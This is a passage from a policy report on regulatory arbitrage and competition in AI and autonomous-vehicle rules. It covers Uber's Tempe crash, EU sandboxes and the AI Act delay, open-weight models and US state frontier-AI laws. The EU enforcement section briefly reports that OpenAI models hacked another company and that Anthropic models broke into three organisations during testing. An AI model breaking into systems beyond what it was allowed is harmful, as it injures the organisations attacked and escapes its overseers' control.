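Two further facts make the move look less like an escape from strict rules. Uber had already begun testing on public roads in Arizona in August 2016, according to emails described by the US broadcaster VOA. (The governor's office denied that the tests were secret.) Uber also soon returned to California. AP's *Uber self-driving cars to return to California streets* (2017) reports that Uber accepted a permit there in March 2017 for two cars and 48 approved backup drivers.

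By early 2018 Uber was testing self-driving cars in San Francisco, Pittsburgh, Toronto and two Arizona cities. It had only two cars in California, compared with 40 cars and 254 operators at its centre in Tempe, Arizona. The difference between the two states' rules may have affected how much testing Uber did in each, but it did not keep Uber out of California for long.

### The crash in Tempe

On 18 March 2018, an Uber test car with an automated driving system killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the federal agency that investigates transport accidents, reconstructed the crash from the car's data. NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) describes failures in the software, the supervision of the car and the company that ran it.

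The car detected the woman 5.6 seconds before impact, while driving itself at 45 miles per hour. The software kept changing its classification of her between vehicle, bicycle and other, and discarded her earlier positions each time, so it could not predict her path. Its design also did not account for people crossing outside a crosswalk. It recognised an emergency 1.2 seconds before impact, but then delayed braking for one second, as it was designed to do in case of a false alarm. By then, braking within its normal limits could not prevent the collision, and Uber had designed the system not to brake harder just to reduce the force of an impact. The car sounded an alert and began to slow gradually.

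Volvo had fitted the car with its own emergency braking, but Uber's system switched this off whenever it was driving. Volvo later simulated 20 versions of the woman's movements. With Volvo's braking active, the car avoided her in 17 of them and slowed to less than 10 miles per hour in the other three.

That left the operator in the driver's seat to prevent a crash. A television programme was streaming to her phone account throughout the trip, and she looked down towards the centre console for about a third of the time the car was moving. She looked up one second before the crash. The NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the collision or reduce its force.

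Uber put two people in each car until the autumn of 2017, then cut this to one, which let it run more cars. It had no safety division and no formal safety plan, and it seldom checked the video from inside its cars. Investigators found no sign that anyone had reviewed this operator's recordings before the crash.

The NTSB identified the operator's distraction as the probable cause. It listed Uber's poor risk assessment and supervision, the pedestrian's decision to cross where she did, and Arizona's "insufficient oversight" as contributing factors. Arizona had no extra requirements for companies that tested with a person on board, so Uber never had to submit a plan. The state had a Self-Driving Oversight Committee, but the Arizona Department of Transportation describes its job as advising public agencies on how best to advance testing.

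### Did the difference in rules cause the death?

The NTSB blamed Arizona for supervising too little, but that does not mean California's rules would have saved the woman. California required a trained operator who actively monitored the car. Uber's operator had completed about three weeks of training, and the company banned phone use. The NTSB's list of conditions for a Californian permit does not include having a second person in the car or leaving the manufacturer's emergency brakes on. Uber also held a Californian permit when it cut its crews to one person.

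California's officials could ask an applicant for more documents, and a careful reviewer might have noticed that Uber had no safety plan, but there is no evidence that any reviewer did. Pennsylvania, where Uber's self-driving division had its headquarters, had no guidance on testing before the Tempe crash. In July 2018 it published guidance that called for either a second operator or enhanced training for tests above 25 miles per hour. This would have applied to a car with one operator travelling at 45, but state officials told the NTSB that the crash had strongly influenced the guidance.

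There is therefore fairly good evidence that lax rules made Arizona attractive, but only weak evidence that California's rules would have prevented the death. But a state that attracts more testing takes on more of the risk, even if each mile is no more dangerous there than elsewhere. Arizona suspended Uber's testing eight days after the crash, though in November 2019 other companies could still test there the way Uber had.

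The NTSB found no comprehensive study of whether any state's rules made testing safer. It also noted that a developer wanting to report fewer disengagements under California's rules could set its system to keep driving for longer in risky situations. The agency asked the federal regulator to require and evaluate a safety report from every company that tests, which would have set a national minimum. It did not recommend adopting California's rules nationwide. Only 16 companies had filed such reports voluntarily, while 62 had obtained California permits, so many developers evidently thought that access to the state's roads was worth the paperwork.

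### When a company stays away for other reasons

Tesla's robotaxis show how hard it can be to tell regulatory arbitrage from a product that isn't ready. The Star's *Musk touts California robotaxis but Tesla does nothing to get permits* (February 2026) reported that Tesla was running a small pilot in Austin, Texas, which had far fewer regulatory barriers than California, and that its "robotaxi" service around San Francisco used human drivers. NDTV's *Elon Musk's California Robotaxi Plan Faces Roadblock* adds that Tesla had only California's entry-level permit and had not applied for others.

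Tesla might have been avoiding California's scrutiny. Bryant Walker Smith, a law professor who has advised California's regulator, gave another explanation in Aaj News' *Tesla touts California robotaxis but does nothing to get permits*, saying of Tesla that "regulators are ready, and they are not." Tesla said it was being cautious about new markets.

Later figures fit Smith's explanation better. When new Texas rules took effect in May 2026 and made fleet sizes public, Tesla had registered 42 vehicles, compared with Waymo's 577, according to Bloomberg's *Tesla Reveals Its Texas Robotaxi Fleet Is Dwarfed by Waymo's* (2026). If California's rules had been the main obstacle, Tesla should have expanded quickly in Texas. Tesla was also willing to apply for a permit in Nevada, which allowed it to run up to 5,000 driverless vehicles in its first year, and Waymo up to 1,000, according to Nevada Department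 of Business & Industry's *Nevada Transportation Authority Approves Autonomous Vehicle Network Applications* (2026).

### Choosing among the EU's sandboxes

Companies may be able to shop for a regulator even when the same law applies everywhere. The AI Act requires each EU member state to set up a regulatory sandbox, where a company can test a new AI system for a limited time under official supervision. National authorities run the sandboxes, and a company can choose which one to apply to. In *Operationalising AI Regulatory Sandboxes under the EU AI Act*, Ahern (2025) warns that this could lead to "sandbox arbitrage".

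Suppose a company has built a tool that ranks job applicants. Country A's officials want extensive tests for bias before they will write a favourable report, while country B's officials have less expertise and want to attract start-ups. The company applies to B's sandbox. When it leaves, it receives a report of its activities and results, and the Act requires inspectors and certifiers to take such reports "positively into account". The company then sells the tool in both countries, supported by B's interpretation of the law.

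The Act also lets the European Commission make rules giving sandbox participation the same legal effect throughout the EU, which would save companies from repeating work. But if the authorities remain unequal, equal recognition makes the easiest sandbox more valuable. Ahern therefore wants detailed common guidance on how the sandboxes operate, but does not argue for a single central sandbox.

So far, companies gain only modest benefits from joining a sandbox. A sandbox can't certify that a system complies with the Act, and other laws still apply inside it. Participants who follow the agreed plan in good faith can't be fined under the Act, but they remain liable if they injure someone. They may also have to show trade secrets to officials who deal with their competitors. Large companies may prefer to hire lawyers and, once the harmonised standards are ready, follow those, which bring a presumption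 of compliance.

A place in a sandbox may still help a start-up raise money. Giulio Cornelli and colleagues found that after financial technology firms entered Britain's sandbox, they raised about 15 per cent more capital than firms that had not. This gives governments a reason to make their sandboxes attractive, though not necessarily lax, because investors may value a regulator's close attention.

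Ahern reviewed the member states' plans as of June 2025, when only Spain had a sandbox running under the AI Act. Spain's had received 44 applications and accepted 12. Companies can only engage in arbitrage if they have at least two sandboxes to choose from, so Ahern's argument was a forecast, based partly on uneven national enforcement of the GDPR.

### Products withheld from the EU

Delayed launches are the most common kind of completed act. These are some of the best-known cases:

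| Product | What the company did | Reason given at the time | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT (OpenAI) | Blocked users in Italy from the end of March 2023 | Order from Italy's data protection authority | Returned after four weeks with clearer privacy information and an age check |
| Bard (Google) | Postponed its EU launch in June 2023 | Ireland's data protection regulator had not received a privacy assessment | Launched in July 2023 |
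| Meta AI | Put off its European launch in June 2024 | Irish regulator asked Meta to delay training on Europeans' posts | Launched in March 2025 with text functions only |
| Apple Intelligence | Announced in June 2024 that it would hold back the features in the EU | The Digital Markets Act, an EU competition law | Reached iPhones in the EU in spring 2025 |
| Llama 3.2 image-reading models (Meta) | Denied a licence to developers based in the EU in September 2024 | "Unpredictable" EU regulation | Meta kept the exclusion for Llama 4 in April 2025 |

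The four consumer services all arrived within a year. Each dispute was about privacy or competition law, so these cases are poor evidence of how companies respond to safety tests. The Italian dispute did change the product, because Italy's authority got OpenAI to explain how it used people's data and to let them object. OpenAI offered some of these controls outside Italy too.

The reasons in the table came from companies and regulators that were arguing with each other at the time. A company may delay a launch because it needs time to comply, because it hopes disappointed customers will pressure the regulator, or both. The length of the delay doesn't show which reason mattered more.

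The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a Washington think tank, says such delays harm American companies. Its *Foreign Regulations Are Undermining Western AI Competitiveness and Benefiting China* says that Microsoft postponed its AI assistant in Europe because it was unsure what the Digital Markets Act required, and that Meta spent 590,000 engineering hours complying with the same law. ITIF contrasts those hours with work on safety systems, but gives no evidence that Meta would have spent them on safety.

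A delay can protect people from local harms, such as misuse of their personal data, while other countries discover the product's faults, but it also denies those people the product's benefits in the meantime. It gives little protection against a weakest-link risk.

### Serving a strict market from outside

Some companies stay abroad and deny that the strict market's law applies to them. In January 2025 Italy's data protection authority asked the Chinese developer DeepSeek how its chatbot used Italians' personal data. DeepSeek replied that it did not operate in Italy and that European law did not apply to it. The authority ordered DeepSeek to stop processing Italians' data, and the app disappeared from Apple's and Google's Italian app stores, but people in Italy could still reach the website.

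Clearview AI, an American company, built a facial-recognition database from photographs on the web. It said it had no office or customers in the EU. Italy, Greece and France each fined it €20 million in 2022, and the Netherlands fined it €30.5 million in 2024. The Dutch regulator said the earlier fines had not changed the company's behaviour, and it was considering whether it could hold the directors personally liable.

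A regulator has the most power over a foreign company when that company wants something in the regulator's territory. Google answered the Irish regulator's questions because it wanted European users and advertisers. Clearview wanted only photographs that anyone could collect from abroad, so regulators had less power over it. Removal from the app stores hurt DeepSeek, but Italians could still use its technology without its app or website.

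### Why open weights weaken local rules

DeepSeek also publishes its models' weights, the numbers that a model learns in training and that determine how it behaves. Anyone with the weights and suitable computers can run the model without its developer. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) notes that the developer can't recall copies of the weights.

Most rules for AI services are written for models that users reach through a company. A regulator can order that company to block dangerous requests, keep records or switch the service off. When a model's weights are open, a user can download them from a country with no such rule and run the model at home, where no company sees the requests. The user can also remove the model's safeguards with a little more training, at low cost. Özcan and colleagues cite research in which users accidentally weakened a model's safeguards while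 adapting it for other purposes.

Licences don't reliably prevent prohibited uses of AI models. Meta's terms forbid military use, but Chinese military researchers allegedly used its models. Meta also barred EU developers from using the Llama 3.2 image-reading models, but this too depended on people obeying the licence.

A local rule can still govern companies that build a downloaded model into a product. A hospital in Milan has to follow EU law wherever its software comes from. The largest models also need expensive servers, so a government could place legal duties on the firms that rent out those servers. Neither measure would do much about a small model on a private computer, and Özcan and colleagues found that the most downloaded models vary widely in size, with some about 400 times larger than others.

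That leaves checks before release. The EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose models asks developers to concentrate on safeguards and documentation before they publish the weights. Developers that don't follow the code may do less. Özcan and colleagues point out that one company can freely publish, with little evaluation, a model that another would consider too dangerous to release.

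## Evidence on how countries respond to each other's AI rules

Governments do not necessarily weaken strict AI rules just because companies can avoid them. Since 2021, some governments have dropped or postponed AI laws while others have passed new ones. In the summer of 2026, the EU postponed one part of its AI Act and began enforcing another within the same week. The motives behind these changes are harder to establish than their dates.

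### The expected race to regulate

Shortly before the European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, Smuha (2021) argued in *From a 'Race to AI' to a 'Race to AI Regulation'* that countries competing to develop AI would also compete to regulate it, because the first to write the rules could gain an advantage. On this view, a race to the bottom did not seem the most likely outcome.

Suppose country A requires companies to test AI systems for bias. A's companies learn to comply, as do companies in country B that want to sell in A. B's exporters now bear a cost that companies selling only within B avoid, so they lobby B's government to require the same of everyone. B copies A's rule, and A's companies have a head start in following it. This is one route to the Brussels effect, and it works only if A is a large market open to foreign companies. Smuha cites the GDPR as a precedent, which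 other countries imitated partly so that their companies could serve European customers.

Smuha thought the feared race to the bottom had not fully happened. Governments had begun to see public trust as a commercial asset, and the OECD and the G20 group of large economies had both adopted common AI principles in 2019. But those principles were not binding and required little of the governments that signed them, so signing was weak evidence that a government would accept a real disadvantage for the sake of safety.

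She also doubted that competition between governments would lead them to the best rules. Governments could not easily compare how well their laws worked, and large ones were slow to change course. A government might also see no need to restrict AI systems that did harm only abroad, such as tools for interfering in foreign elections.

### The AI Act from adoption to delay

The AI Act came under competitive pressure before it became law. In November 2023, France, Germany and Italy proposed that developers of general-purpose models follow codes of conduct instead of binding rules. Mistral in France and Aleph Alpha in Germany, two young companies building such models, had lobbied for lighter regulation. The negotiators kept binding duties but applied the strictest ones only to the most capable models.

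The law then took effect in stages, and the EU changed the schedule along the way.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 1 August 2024 | The AI Act enters into force |
| 2 February 2025 | Bans on certain uses of AI begin to apply |
| 2 August 2025 | Duties for developers of general-purpose models begin, with no power yet to enforce them |
| 19 November 2025 | The Commission proposes delaying the rules for high-risk systems |
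| June 2026 | The European Parliament and the Council, which represents national governments, approve the delay |
| 27 July 2026 | The amendments enter into force |
| 2 August 2026 | Enforcement begins for general-purpose models; the first high-risk rules would have applied from this date |
| 2 December 2027 | New date for high-risk uses such as recruitment |
| 2 August 2028 | New date for high-risk AI built into products such as lifts |

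Six days before the high-risk rules for uses such as recruitment were due to start, they were postponed by 16 months. The rules for AI in products were postponed by a year.

Some of the effect will outlast the delay. The European Union's amending law, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), confirms that a type of system already on the market when the rules begin can stay on sale without meeting them until its design changes significantly. If a company first sells a recruitment tool in November 2027, later customers can buy the same tool without the protections the Act requires. The delay gives companies more time to bring such tools to market.

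The amendments also permanently relaxed some duties. Companies had to ensure that staff working with AI knew enough about it, but now they only have to take measures to support that knowledge. Relief for small companies now extends to somewhat larger ones. Most AI in machinery now falls under separate machinery law, to which the Commission must add equivalent safety requirements.

Other changes made the EU's rules stricter, including a ban from December 2026 on AI systems that make child sexual abuse material or sexual images of real people without their consent. Agence Europe's *European Parliament gives final green light to simplification of EU rules* links the ban on non-consensual sexual images to a scandal over Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI. Parliament passed the package by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions. According to the University of Turku's *One Technology, Three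 Regulatory Paths*, Parliament and the Council had also restored some obligations that the Commission wanted to remove.

### Why the EU delayed

The amending law says the rules were delayed because technical standards, official guidance and the national authorities that would enforce the rules were late. This explanation is accurate but incomplete. The European standards bodies had missed both their 2025 deadlines. *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (Gao, 2026) reports that only eight member states had named a single contact point for AI supervision by March 2026, though all were required to do so by August 2025.

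Officials also talked about competitiveness. A minister from Cyprus, which chaired the Council of the EU, called the law a step towards "a more competitive European Union" in the Council's statement *Artificial Intelligence* of 29 June 2026. The statement traces the package to two reports on Europe's economy, by the former Italian prime ministers Mario Draghi and Enrico Letta, and describes ten simplification packages on subjects as different as farming and chemicals. The EU was therefore worried about its economy in general, and might have loosened some AI rules even if no other country had weakened its own.

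Companies also lobbied to simplify the Act. DIGITALEUROPE's *AI omnibus a necessary pause to enable real simplification* (2026) says the trade association had led industry calls for this since early 2025. The standards bodies missed their first deadline that April, so the campaign probably began before anyone could be sure how late the standards would be. The Irish Times' *EU set to water down landmark AI Act* (2025) reported intense pressure from large technology companies and the US government.

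The form of the delay helps to separate these explanations. The Commission first proposed that the high-risk rules start once standards or other guidance were available. According to CADE's *EU’s Digital Omnibus proposes major delay to AI Act high-risk rules*, the Commission could have declared these ready early, and companies would then have had six months or a year to comply, depending on the system. A government that only wanted weaker rules would have had little reason to allow an early start. Parliament and the Council chose fixed dates instead, to give companies certainty. The rules will now wait until those dates even if the standards are ready sooner, but another postponement would need a new law.

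Unreadiness doesn't explain the permanent changes. A company can train its staff without a European technical standard, and the main reason given in the amending law for weakening the training duty is the burden on smaller firms. Unreadiness may also be partly political, since a government that dislikes a rule has less reason to appoint an enforcer quickly.

American pressure further complicates the evidence. In August 2025, President Donald Trump threatened tariffs on countries whose digital rules, in his view, discriminated against American companies. If the EU gave way to that threat, it was responding to another government, but to protect its exports rather than to stop AI companies from moving to a country with laxer rules. A common minimum standard for AI would do little about such a threat. According to Bloomberg Government's *EU Commission Could Address AI Act Concerns in Nov. 19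 Package* (2025), a Commission spokesman who was asked about American pressure said it was not for another country to decide. He would probably have said this whether or not the pressure had influenced the Commission.

### Enforcement against the largest developers

The EU did not delay its rules for general-purpose models, the kind built by the companies at the centre of the international contest over AI. Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to evaluate these models, restrict access to them and fine their developers up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, notes that these powers apply wherever the developer is based.

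The AI Office, the Commission body that supervises these models, sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. On 11 September, a Commission spokesman said developers needed to "get their house in order" and that the EU could recall models in extreme cases (Cornelißen, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*, 2026).

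He was responding to a series of accidents. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its models had hacked another company, and Anthropic then said its own models had broken into three organisations during testing. Brando Benifei, who had helped steer the AI Act through Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of the OpenAI incident from a company blog post. In this case, officials moved towards stricter enforcement because of evidence of danger, while still worrying about competitiveness.

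The Commission's enforcement capacity is small relative to its powers. *Brussels responds to explosion of AI risks with a new team* (McNeil, 2026) reports that it added 38 people to the AI Office. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a report by the think tank Pour Demain that recommended at least 160 staff for general-purpose models by 2030. Having too few inspectors can weaken even a strict rule. In early December 2026, the Commission was still preparing its first formal investigations of developers.

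### South Korea, Canada and the United Kingdom

South Korea went ahead with its AI Basic Act, which the National Assembly passed on 26 December 2024 and took effect on 22 January 2026. Like the EU, South Korea places extra duties on AI used in sensitive areas such as health care and hiring, requires labels on some AI-generated content, and sets safety duties for models trained with more than a certain amount of computation.

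But South Korea's law is less strict than the EU's. Its computation threshold is ten times the level at which the EU presumes that a model poses a "systemic risk", and its maximum fine is 30 million won, or about $20,000. The government also promised not to impose fines for at least the first year, to give companies time to prepare. South Korea adopted a law that partly resembles the EU's while aiming to become one of the world's three leading AI powers, which looks more like selective borrowing than a race toward stricter or looser rules.

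Canada's government introduced the Artificial Intelligence and Data Act in June 2022, as part of a larger bill, and wanted it to be compatible with the EU's approach. Critics complained that the bill left too much for ministers to define later and that the government had consulted too few people. The bill was still in committee on 6 January 2025, when Prime Minister Justin Trudeau announced his resignation and the suspension of Parliament, which ended all unfinished government bills.

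Canada's AI bill lapsed when Parliament was suspended for reasons unrelated to AI, before Trump returned to office, so foreign competition did not cause it to fail. The government's decision not to revive the bill is more relevant. In June 2025, Canada's new AI minister, Evan Solomon, said the government would put less emphasis on warnings and regulation so that the economy could benefit. He also remarked that the United States and China had no wish to accept constraints. This is one of the clearest official references to lax regulation in rival countries, although the original bill had enough domestic critics to make any government hesitate to revive it.

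In July 2024, the United Kingdom's new Labour government said it would place binding requirements on developers of the most powerful AI models. In February 2025, the *Guardian* reported that ministers had delayed the bill, partly to align with the Trump administration and partly because they worried that regulation might make Britain less attractive to AI companies. The government later spoke of a broader bill that would also cover copyright, but had not published it by the end of 2025.

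Of these three countries, Britain best fits the pattern of a race to the bottom. It planned new AI requirements before the change of government in Washington and delayed them afterwards, reportedly for fear of losing AI business. However, that report relied on unnamed sources, and the dispute over copyright gave ministers a domestic reason to wait. The planned requirements had also never taken effect, so Britain failed to strengthen its rules but did not weaken existing ones.

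### Has the Brussels effect appeared?

South Korea's law shows some EU influence, and Vietnam passed a law in December 2025 that also sorts AI systems by risk. Japan instead passed a law in May 2025 that promotes AI and has no penalties for companies. Four years after Smuha's article, fewer countries had closely copied the AI Act than the comparison with the GDPR might have suggested.

This may be partly because American developers have less reason than expected to ask Washington to copy the EU's law. Exporters were expected to lobby their own governments for similar rules so that domestic rivals would bear the same costs. But nearly all the leading American developers sell in Europe, so they have few important domestic rivals that escape EU rules. They gain more by asking the EU to relax its law than by asking Washington to copy it. The pressure that the Irish Times reported was aimed at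 relaxing the EU law.

China has added binding rules without following the EU's model. Its main rules on algorithms, synthetic media and generative AI date from 2022 and 2023, before the AI Act became law. Since September 2025, it has required visible labels on AI-generated content, as well as hidden ones that software can read. The EU's labelling duties began 11 months later. In April 2026, ten Chinese government departments issued a guideline calling for ethics committees at organisations working on AI and for expert reviews of some high-risk projects, according to the University of Turku.

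These measures do not fit the idea that China and the United States simply keep removing rules to keep up with each other. They also do not show that China is safer, because many of them help the state control information. Rules against content that might shape public opinion can become stricter without adding protection against dangerous models.

Elsewhere, governments have agreed on subjects more than on rules. In *Pragmatic pluralism*, Turobov, Coyle and Harding (2025) studied 327 documents published between 2015 and 2024 by the African Union, the G20, the Southeast Asian group ASEAN and the Asia-Pacific group APEC. All four groups gave priority to the same ten themes but proposed different tools. To reduce bias in AI systems, for example, APEC favoured supervised trials of new products, while the African Union wanted data that better represented Africans.

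Turobov and colleagues call this "functional equivalence" and argue that different tools can achieve similar outcomes. Their evidence covers what the groups said they wanted, not whether AI systems became less biased. It does show that governments can keep different rules without any of them having been pressured into lax ones.

### Do safety techniques flow back to lax markets?

The economist Raghuram Rajan argued in Chicago Booth's *AI Doesn't Need One-Size-Fits-All Regulation* (2025) that companies might spread the benefits of strict rules even if governments don't copy them. American developers can experiment and grow quickly at home, he reasoned, but will meet stricter rules when they expand to Europe. By then they will have the money and motive to find cheap ways to comply, and they may bring those methods back to the United States. In his view, the difference in rules would produce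 more innovation and, eventually, more safety in both places.

Rajan called this the ideal scenario and expected reality to be messier, because American companies could cause worldwide harm before European regulators caught up, and Europe could discourage useful products. He also faulted the United States for tending to wait until an industry is rich enough to resist regulation, and Europe for tending to act when the new industry is weak and established companies dominate the debate.

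Earlier changes to digital products give his argument mixed support:

| Company and change | Where it applied |
|---|---|
| Microsoft gave customers the main privacy rights in the GDPR (2018) | Worldwide |
| Facebook prepared new terms for the GDPR (2018) | It moved about 1.5 billion users outside Europe to US terms, so the GDPR would not cover them |
| OpenAI added privacy controls during its dispute with Italy (2023) | Some also became available elsewhere |
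| Apple allowed rival app stores on iPhones under EU competition law (2024) | The EU, but not the United States |
| Meta let people object to AI training on their public posts (2025) | Europe; Americans had no equivalent right |

These cases concern privacy and competition, but they suggest when a change is likely to spread to other countries. A company can switch a legal right or menu option on or off by user location. It has more reason to keep a change everywhere if maintaining two versions is expensive or customers elsewhere want it too. Training two versions of a frontier model would cost far more than maintaining two privacy menus, so safeguards built into the model should spread more readily than those added around it.

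Some restrictions on Grok apply worldwide, and others apply only where the law requires them. In January 2026, after the scandal over sexual images, Musk's social network X said it had stopped Grok's account, for all users, from editing photographs of real people to put them in revealing clothes. But it blocked users from generating some similar images only in places where those images were illegal. The global restriction followed public outrage as well as legal threats, so it can't be attributed to the law alone.

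Some safety techniques began with companies and later appeared in government rules. Anthropic and OpenAI published frameworks in 2023 for testing models for dangerous capabilities, when no US federal law required them to. The EU's code of practice of July 2025 then asked developers to adopt such frameworks. Google launched an invisible watermark for AI-generated images in 2023, three years before the EU's duty to mark such content began to apply. The companies may have been preparing for future law, but they developed these methods before a strict market forced them to.

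Strict markets are still relevant, because the EU can demand information about how a developer manages a risk even if the developer abandons its own voluntary framework for that risk. Rajan's mechanism may therefore matter more for keeping safeguards in place than for inventing them. Like market-access rules, it offers little protection against downloadable models.

### How far this shows a race to the bottom

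In a race to the bottom, we would expect governments to relax their rules most where companies can most easily move. The EU's delay fits this pattern only partly. It came after the United States turned against AI regulation, and EU officials said they wanted to compete with the United States and China. But a developer that moved abroad would still have to meet the high-risk rules to sell in the EU.

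The EU meanwhile kept its schedule for the rules on general-purpose models, where competition with the United States and China is most intense. If fear of losing frontier developers had driven the package, the EU should have delayed those rules first. But it may also have kept them because most of the companies they affect are American, so Europe would lose less business. The rules it delayed put more of the cost on European companies that build or use AI in hiring, medicine and manufacturing.

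The cases of South Korea, Canada and Britain don't settle how countries respond to each other's AI rules, because too much changed at once. Between late 2024 and the end of 2025, the United States reversed its federal policy, Trump threatened tariffs, Canada changed prime ministers, and AI systems improved quickly. The countries also watched each other, so their decisions weren't independent. Four cases of delay might reflect one shared cause, such as American pressure, and reveal little about what each government would have done on its own.

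Comparing rules within one government would provide better evidence. If ministers repeatedly weakened duties on companies that could leave, while keeping equally expensive duties on companies that could not, competition for business would be the likely cause. Records of how ministers expected companies to respond would also help.

On present evidence, competition between countries has probably helped delay or soften some AI laws, most plausibly in Britain. It has not led countries to weaken their rules generally or one after another, since South Korea, China and the EU all brought new duties into force in 2025 and 2026. The case for a common minimum standard is therefore stronger if it rests on the risk that one country's weak rules endanger others than if it rests on the claim that countries are already racing to weaken their rules.

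## Evidence from AI laws in the US states

American states should be easier to learn from than the countries in the previous section. They share a currency and a national economy, and their laws apply to the same AI companies, so two states with different AI laws have fewer other differences between them. Supporters of state AI laws often call the states "laboratories of democracy", and the states have now passed enough of these laws to test that description.

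### Where the laboratory argument comes from

The argument comes from Justice Louis Brandeis's dissent in a 1932 Supreme Court case about ice. In 1925 Oklahoma had begun requiring a licence to make and sell ice, which officials could refuse if existing sellers already met local demand. A licensed company sued a competitor named Liebmann for opening an ice plant without a licence, and the Court struck the law down. Brandeis conceded that such licensing might do more harm than good, but thought the Court should let a state find out, since the experiment posed no risk to the rest of the country.

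Brandeis defended a state's right to try a policy. He did not claim that anyone would measure the result, and people can easily learn nothing from a new law. To work as an experiment, a law has to differ from what other places do, and somebody has to record the outcome it was meant to change. That outcome has to be compared with outcomes in similar places or in the same place earlier, and other governments must be able to see the results.

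Suppose state A requires employers to test recruitment software for bias and state B does not. To find out whether testing helps, somebody needs to measure how often the software rejects equally qualified men and women in each state. If state A's officials only count the test reports that employers file, they will learn whether employers obey the law but not whether it reduces bias.

### How many laws there are

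State lawmakers introduced more than 1,200 AI bills in 2025, nearly twice as many as in 2024, and enacted almost 150, according to *Mapping AI Policy* (Curl and Rozenshtein, 2026). By March 2026, lawmakers in 45 states had introduced another 1,561, according to FREOPP, a free-market think tank. These totals depend heavily on what counts as an AI bill. *Let a Thousand AI Regimes Bloom* (Zhang, 2025) counted 210 bills that would regulate the private sector as of October 2025.

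Many state AI laws address the same few harms. Curl and Rozenshtein report that nearly all states ban sexual deepfakes, and more than half ban deceptive AI-generated campaign material or require a disclaimer on it. Federal courts blocked Hawaii's and California's laws on campaign material because they might have suppressed parody and satire. Other states can use those rulings to learn what the Constitution allows, but not whether such laws protect voters from deception.

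### What New York and Illinois took from California

California's first attempt to regulate frontier models, SB 1047, would have required developers to be able to shut down their models and imposed duties on companies that rent out computing power. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024 and asked a group of experts for advice. A year later he signed a lighter law, SB 53. New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025, and Illinois followed with SB 315 in 2026.

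All three laws require the largest developers to publish a plan for preventing catastrophes, such as a model helping someone make a biological weapon. The table draws on *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison by the Washington think tank CSIS.

| Provision | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published safety plan | Required | Required | Required |
| Deadline for reporting a serious incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 15 days |
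| Deadline if someone is in imminent danger | 24 hours | 24 hours | 24 hours |
| Protection for whistleblowers | Yes | No | Yes |
| Independent outside review | Optional, but the developer must disclose whether it had one | Same as California | Required |

New York and Illinois also adopted California's threshold of 50 deaths for a catastrophe, whereas earlier bills had set it at 100. None of the three laws includes SB 1047's shutdown requirement.

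### Did they copy evidence or a convenient text?

New York and Illinois legislators acted too early to know whether California's AI law prevented any harm. New York's governor signed her state's law before California's had taken effect. Illinois legislators had sent theirs to the governor by mid-June 2026 (ABC News, *Trump tried to block state AI regulations*, 2026), when California's had been in force for less than six months.

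CSIS suggests that SB 53 had a "lock-in effect": once it became law, other bills quickly moved towards its text. That text was convenient to copy because it had already passed a legislature, been signed by a governor and survived industry lobbying. New York's bill, for example, dropped its original ban on releasing models that posed too great a risk, and its earlier coverage of some smaller models derived from larger ones.

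Expert advice also influenced the laws. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer et al., 2025), which Newsom had requested, recommended more transparency, whistleblower protections and outside evaluation. California and New York tended to adopt the recommendations that companies opposed least. Both states considered requiring outside evaluation but dropped it amid industry opposition, and New York also dropped the whistleblower protections.

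The central requirement was also close to what leading developers already did voluntarily, which makes it practical but doesn't show that the practice is good enough. CSIS cites SaferAI's rating of companies that had published safety plans, in which the best company scored 34 per cent for risk management. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from the conservative think tank AEI, defends compulsory transparency as the right starting point because the technology changes faster than detailed rules can.

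Copying has also reproduced a possible mistake. California's law applies only to models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, by developers with at least $500 million in annual revenue, and New York adopted the same test. CSIS cites estimates from May 2026 that three known models exceeded that amount of computation. About 15 more fell between 10²⁵ and 10²⁶, where the EU's strictest duties already apply. (Many companies don't disclose how much computation they use, so these counts are rough.)

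When Newsom vetoed SB 1047, he warned that smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous as the models the bill covered. A draft of SB 53 would have required the attorney general to propose ways to deal with such models, but the final law left this out. If a dangerous model falls below the threshold, neither California's law nor New York's will cover it, much as the states that copied California's 1931 trade law also copied its errors.

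Illinois has added outside auditors who check whether developers follow their own safety plans. The effect will be hard to measure by comparing states, because a developer that improves its testing for Illinois will probably sell the same model in California. Officials could instead record how often auditors find a broken promise that the developer had not reported.

Reporting deadlines are easier to compare. A single accident could require a report to New York within three days and to California within 15, so officials could see what each state learned and when. California must publish a yearly summary of the incidents reported to it, starting in 2027.

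### Colorado's law that never took effect

In May 2024 Colorado became the first state to pass a broad AI law. It covered systems that help decide things like who gets a job or a loan, and required reasonable care to prevent discrimination. Companies would have had to run risk-management programmes and assess the impact of their systems. Governor Jared Polis signed it "with reservations" and asked people to improve it before it took effect, according to Bloomberg Government's *Sweeping Colorado AI Bill Signed by Governor as He Urges Changes* (2024).

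Legislators then delayed the law's start date from February to June 2026, as Cassie Boyle describes in *Colorado*. According to Colorado House Democrats, a task force convened by the governor spent six months on a new framework. Elon Musk's company xAI sued to block the original law, and the attorney general agreed temporarily not to enforce it.

On 1 May 2026, Colorado senators introduced a bill to replace the state's 2024 AI law. It passed the Senate by 34 votes to 1 and the House by 57 to 6, and Governor Polis signed it on 14 May (Colorado General Assembly, *Automated Decision-Making Technology*, 2026). Its duties are due to begin on 1 January 2027. The law firm Morrison Foerster (2026) notes that the 2024 law will therefore never take effect.

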